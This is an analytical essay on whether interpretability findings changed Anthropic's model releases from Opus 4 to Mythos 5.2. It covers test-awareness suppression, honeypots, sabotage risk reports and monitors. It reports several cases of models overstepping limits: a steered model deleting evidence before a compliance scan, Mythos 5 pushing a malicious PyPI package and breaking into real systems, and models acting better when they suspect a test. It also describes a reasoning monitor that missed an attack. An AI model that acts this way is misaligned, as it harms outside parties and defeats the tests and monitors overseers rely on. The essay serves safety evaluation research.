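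An interpretability audit would be most useful for the claim about goals, but Anthropic (2025) states that it did not use interpretability or other tools for examining the model's internals "in any significant way". It relied instead on more than a dozen behavioural tests and red-teaming methods, hundreds of hours of people interacting with the model, monitoring, and experience with earlier models. Opus 4 still made basic arithmetic errors, and Anthropic thought a model that unreliable would have revealed any hidden goal at some point. That argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic expected interpretability to provide stronger assurance later against models that deliberately undermine their tests.

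The report could not have changed the release, because Opus 4 was already in use and Anthropic wrote the report as practice for future requirements. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report, its questions exposed a misunderstanding inside Anthropic about how the company had trained Opus 4. Some of the training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. Anthropic moved away from this practice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and credits METR with speeding up some of the changes. METR's influence on training came from its questions about procedure, not from anything measured inside the model.

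### Claude Sonnet 4.5: suppressing the signs of a test

Anthropic first made substantial use of white-box evidence in a release document with Sonnet 4.5, in autumn 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave by making it look as if nobody would notice. The model took no misaligned action in any of them, but more than 80 per cent of the time it also said it was probably being tested. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", Fortune (2025) reported.

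Excluding the scenarios in which the model mentioned a test would have left fewer than 20, and even 20 scenarios without misbehaviour are consistent with a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 14 per cent. The model might also have recognised some of the remaining scenarios as tests without saying so. The researchers therefore tried to weaken the model's ability to recognise tests and run the scenarios again.

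They began by looking for directions in the model's activations that might represent being tested. They compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one and found sparse autoencoder features that were more active on misalignment tests in the final version. They chose four of these, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and added six related features found in other ways. They made four more directions from pairs of sentences, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

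Next they steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token it processed. They adjusted the strength by trial and error, since steering too weakly would have had no visible effect and steering too strongly would have made the model incoherent. They discarded garbled responses and compared the rest with results from the unaltered model, an older model (Claude Sonnet 4), and Sonnet 4.5 steered away from ten randomly chosen features.

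| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, with suppression | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot scenarios | More than 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent | More than 40% |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10% | 0 | 0 | |

In one honeypot, the model worked for a company that had been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and it could delete the evidence before a compliance scan. The unaltered model refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of being tested, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model's unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to its refusal.

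Steering away from random features produced no misaligned actions in the honeypots, which is good evidence that the increase did not come merely from disturbing the model. The control is less convincing for the directions made from sentence pairs, because the researchers matched the strength of the random features only to that of the other features. A direction might also mix recognition of tests with ethical restraint. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule it out. It also can't rule out that steering made the model reason less carefully. The steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when a model misbehaves on its own.

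Two further experiments looked at the question without steering. In one, the researchers exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. For each possible next token they calculated

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score),

where the scores are the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities. With α = 1, the difference between the models doubles. The exaggerated model mentioned being tested more often and earlier, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had suspicions it usually left unspoken. In the other experiment, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and checked whether the four original features predicted its behaviour. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain some of the good behaviour and leave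 most of the variation unexplained.

The researchers also used suppression in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. Suppressing several of the directions increased concerning behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to follow harmful instructions. The researchers did not find the model pursuing hidden goals. The final model still behaved better than Sonnet 4 in most of the experiments, which Anthropic took as a sign that much of the improvement was real.

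That comparison has a weakness, because the researchers reported Sonnet 4's figures without suppressing its awareness of being tested. If Sonnet 4 also behaved better when it recognised a test, its score would understate how badly it could behave. More importantly, the test is still a honeypot even when awareness is suppressed, so the 9 per cent figure does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use, where such temptations are rare and the details are real. Anthropic acknowledges that even perfectly understanding behaviour in contrived tests would probably not make it confident enough about behaviour in the real world.

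Anthropic released the model and called it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet. The white-box results added caveats to that judgement but did not overturn it, and Anthropic recommended that such audits become a standard part of testing before release. When it released Haiku 4.5 soon afterwards, it left out the full results of three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because Haiku so often recognised them as tests. According to the system card passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. It based that decision mainly on what Haiku said, and inferred Haiku's unspoken awareness of being tested from those statements.

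Outside researchers have since tried to check the method on models whose behaviour is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained test models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers can then see whether suppression brings out the behaviour they planted. They can't do this with a commercial model because its true tendencies are unknown.

### Claude Opus 4.6: suppression becomes routine

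By February 2026 Anthropic was using suppression as a regular check. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 explains that the company ran most of the tests its argument depended on both with and without steering against evaluation awareness. Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model. This was a clear change from the Opus 4 report.

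The internal evidence supported the claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goal that it pursued consistently across many situations. Anthropic thought it likely but not certain that the investigation would have caught such a goal. It did not expect to catch misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, unless researchers happened to study those contexts. The coding agent's developer would have the same problem with a fault that appears only when the agent handles payments.

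"Likely" was a judgement rather than a measured detection rate. Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on several sets of deliberately misaligned models, but mostly through automated conversations. These found 7 of 10 planted quirks in one exercise and ranked all four misaligned models below their normal counterparts in another. In a third, a person working with an automated auditor identified three saboteur models and flagged neither of two sound ones. All the test models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and only one exercise involved a serious effort by Anthropic to make the fault hard to find.

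Anthropic did not base its case on interpretability. It wrote that it did not yet understand models' internal states well enough for a definitive assessment, and that it had to look for converging evidence, as people do when judging whether someone is deceiving them. When a monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4.6 completed a hidden side task undetected only 18 per cent of the time. Employees also had to review code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases, so a person could catch some of what the audit had missed. This put Opus 4.6 on rung 2 of the coding agent's ladder for merging code.

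Still, the audit's conclusion affected every part of the risk assessment. Anthropic described eight ways sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. It counted the model's lack of harmful tendencies as a strong protection against three and a moderate one against the other five. One of the three was deliberately poor work on safety research, against which monitoring offered only weak protection.

The report came out after the launch and announced no new restriction based on the internal findings. Anthropic did say that a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw the model from key uses or monitor it much more closely. The evidence it said could lead to restrictions was therefore behaviour rather than a suspicious feature. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) kept the same rating, "very low but not negligible".

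### Mythos Preview: better aligned but riskier

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in its system card as its most capable model, with a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Researchers examined the model's activations for signs that it silently recognised tests. When they suppressed those signs, its behaviour became slightly worse. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, considers this white-box work perhaps the most innovative part of the document.

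Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview divides the risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Interpretability bears mainly on the first. One of Anthropic's arguments relied on its experience with recent models, and it wrote that a "limited amount" of white-box investigation of those models gave further reassurance. It gave this argument less weight than before because the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases.

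Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" because the model could do more and people let it work more independently. Anthropic used it extensively as an autonomous agent inside the company, where it had opportunities to take most of the harmful actions considered in the assessment, although it had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said such errors would be unacceptable for much more capable models.

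Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to only a small set of customers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes this restriction to the model's hacking ability. Inside the company, very broad permissions were accompanied by reassuring evidence about the model's tendencies. Only a small part of that evidence was white-box, and Anthropic did not suggest that the permissions depended on that part.

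### How the August 2026 Risk Report divides the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out a more elaborate argument. It distinguishes misalignment that Anthropic knows about from misalignment that it has missed, and divides the unknown kind into "pervasive" misalignment, which would affect behaviour across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in some. For each kind, the argument can be written as

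risk = P(present) × P(serious attempt, if present) × P(safeguards fail, if attempted).

Adding the three results gives the overall risk from misalignment that arises by accident. Anthropic treats misalignment that someone deliberately engineers as a separate claim. It doesn't defend every factor separately, and it uses words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Is it present? | Would it cause serious harm? | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
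|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has observed it | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Covered by the claim about harm | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Interpretability evidence is used most directly in the second row. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, its examination of the training processes, and its alignment assessment. Interpretability is only one part of the alignment assessment. It contributes less to the third row because, as Anthropic noted in the Opus 4.6 report, researchers can't observe a mechanism that isn't active in the contexts they study.

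These claims follow an earlier one, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the abilities a model would need to pursue a harmful aim without being noticed. Much of the argument depends on it, because a model with such abilities could both pass the alignment assessment and evade the monitors. Two protections that look independent would then fail together.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance of pervasive misalignment, a 50 per cent chance that it would lead to a serious attempt, and a 20 per cent chance that safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 per cent. If the model is good at hiding, a reassuring assessment means less, so the chance of misalignment might be 4 per cent, and safeguards might fail 80 per cent of the time. The risk is then 1.6 per cent, which is 16 times higher, because both of those chances have quadrupled.

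Interpretability could matter most when a model is hiding something, since a model that controls its words may not control its activations. But developers mainly test covert capabilities by asking a model to do something secretly and seeing whether a monitor catches it. Anthropic says its model may have stronger covert capabilities, or more awareness of being evaluated, than the company believes, and it lists both possibilities among the main limitations of its argument.

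The August report also raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the report is dated 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. No finding about a model's internals caused the change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them because they disclosed alarming information that Anthropic could have withheld.

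### What the incidents revealed about earlier audits

Claude Mythos 5 was one of the models involved in those incidents. Anthropic had already reported in its system card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Such a result might justify tighter permissions. Anthropic released the model, which it judged roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview in its behavioural tests.

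Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models attacked real systems. Each began as a security exercise in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository for Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

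Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic at first largely accepted that the model believed this, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later decided that it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs, and concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

In the reassessment, researchers used natural language autoencoders to describe the model's activations in words, and a "template lens" to measure how closely an activation resembled those that usually come before a given word. The results from these interpretability tools weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. Anthropic wrote that it put the most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up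 questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

The behavioural experiments gave clearer results. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. The original model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to admit that it might cause harm, but this did not deter it. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

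These findings led to new tests, including a misconfigured security exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic also hardened its test environments, added monitoring and set new requirements for outside partners. Most of this would have been sensible without any interpretability, since the attacks were visible in the logs. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not warn it of misalignment this severe. The internal finding in the Mythos 5 system card was an early sign of the problem, but it did not show how far the model would go.

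The incident also exposed a limit of monitors that read a model's reasoning. In a later test, one such monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads activations might be less prone to this error, but the interpretability results from this case are too weak to show that it would have done better.

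### Mythos 5.2 and the unmeasured effect of awareness

By the time Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026, Anthropic was routinely scoring evaluation awareness from activations. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the judge links the model's internal recognition of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this level, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

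cheema's complaint is that the system card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right. A judge's view that awareness shaped a choice is also weaker causal evidence than the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the result.

The size of the effect greatly changes what a good test score means. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of test transcripts overall, but never when it recognises the test. If it recognises the test in 43 per cent of transcripts, it misbehaves in 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8 per cent, of the others. If it recognises the test in 96 per cent, it misbehaves in 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25 per cent, of the others. Awareness could also have no effect, in which case the true rate would be 1 per cent in both examples.

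In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 43 per cent, because considering a possibility is different from letting it shape a choice, and the two organisations used different tests. But it leaves evaluators very few cases in which to observe the model when it doesn't suspect a test.

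This complicates one of the most encouraging results for Mythos 5.2. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain a model), it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Help Net Security reported these figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and added that the model said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Training may well have made it more careful, but repeating the sandbox tests with its awareness of being tested suppressed would help show how much of the improvement depended on recognising the test.

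A developer can't assume that the effect of test awareness measured on one model applies to the next. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. On Claude Opus 4.7, however, suppressing the awareness increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

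Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 a "low" rating for misalignment, as it did for Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026). It restricted access to Mythos 5.2 because of concerns about misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Access depends on who the customer is and what they might do with the model's abilities, not on what auditors found in its activations.

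### What METR could examine

Outside reviewers have mostly used evidence other than interpretability. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview, along with background information on earlier models. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access to the model and its visible reasoning. METR was assessing whether the model could speed up AI research, so it had less need to look for hidden goals.

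METR (2026) again used API access and information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.2. It found that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text. These assessments inform decisions about which capability threshold a model has reached, but they do not independently check Anthropic's white-box findings.

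METR's investigation of the cybersecurity incidents may provide a closer check. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it wide access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used white-box methods in safeguards, where the effect is easier to see than in Anthropic's release decisions. Researchers built OpenAI's activation classifiers and Google's misuse probes for Gemini, and each company attached its detectors to a running model. The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI's new requirement, so visible behaviour led to a safeguard based on the model's internals.

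Neither company's public account of these safeguards describes an interpretability audit of a particular model that changed its release, and Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not rely on such an audit. Either company may still have carried out such audits and described them elsewhere or not published them.

### More tests, but no settled releases

Across the Claude cases, internal evidence changed what Anthropic tested more clearly than what it released.

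| Case | What researchers measured inside the model | Weight in the conclusion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Nothing significant | None | A plan to use such tools later |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Signs of recognising a test, then behaviour with them suppressed | Qualified a favourable judgement | Release, and a call for white-box audits to become standard |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, plus several person-weeks of open investigation | One of several supports | Most of the important tests run both ways |
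| Mythos Preview | Unspoken awareness of tests | Limited reassurance | Access restricted because of hacking ability |
| Mythos 5 | Awareness that reckless actions were transgressive | Reported as a concern | Release |
| Cybersecurity incidents | Mismatches between statements and internal state | Weak support for a behavioural finding | New tests and monitoring, mostly prompted by behaviour |
| Mythos 5.2 | Awareness linked to choices in 43% of audit transcripts | Unclear, since the effect is unreported | Release, with access rules based on misuse |

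The Sonnet 4.5 experiments probably had the most lasting influence. They turned a vague worry into something researchers could manipulate and measure, and Anthropic then applied the method to later models. This counts as an action by Orgad and colleagues' standard, because people ran tests they would not otherwise have run. None of the seven cases is a clear public example of an internal finding that led Anthropic to retrain, delay or withhold a model.

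Retraining would be the hardest of these effects to see from outside. If interpretability researchers find a problem in an early version of a model and the training team fixes it, the system card may describe only the repaired model. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the kind of biased reasoning Mythos 5 had shown, but it measured the improvement with a behavioural test.

Published cases also overrepresent releases that went ahead, because companies write system cards mainly for models they release. If an alarming audit stopped a release, the model might never get a system card. The August Risk Report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release. The lack of a planned release is not by itself evidence that an audit stopped it, since companies also keep models internal because of cost, timing or research.
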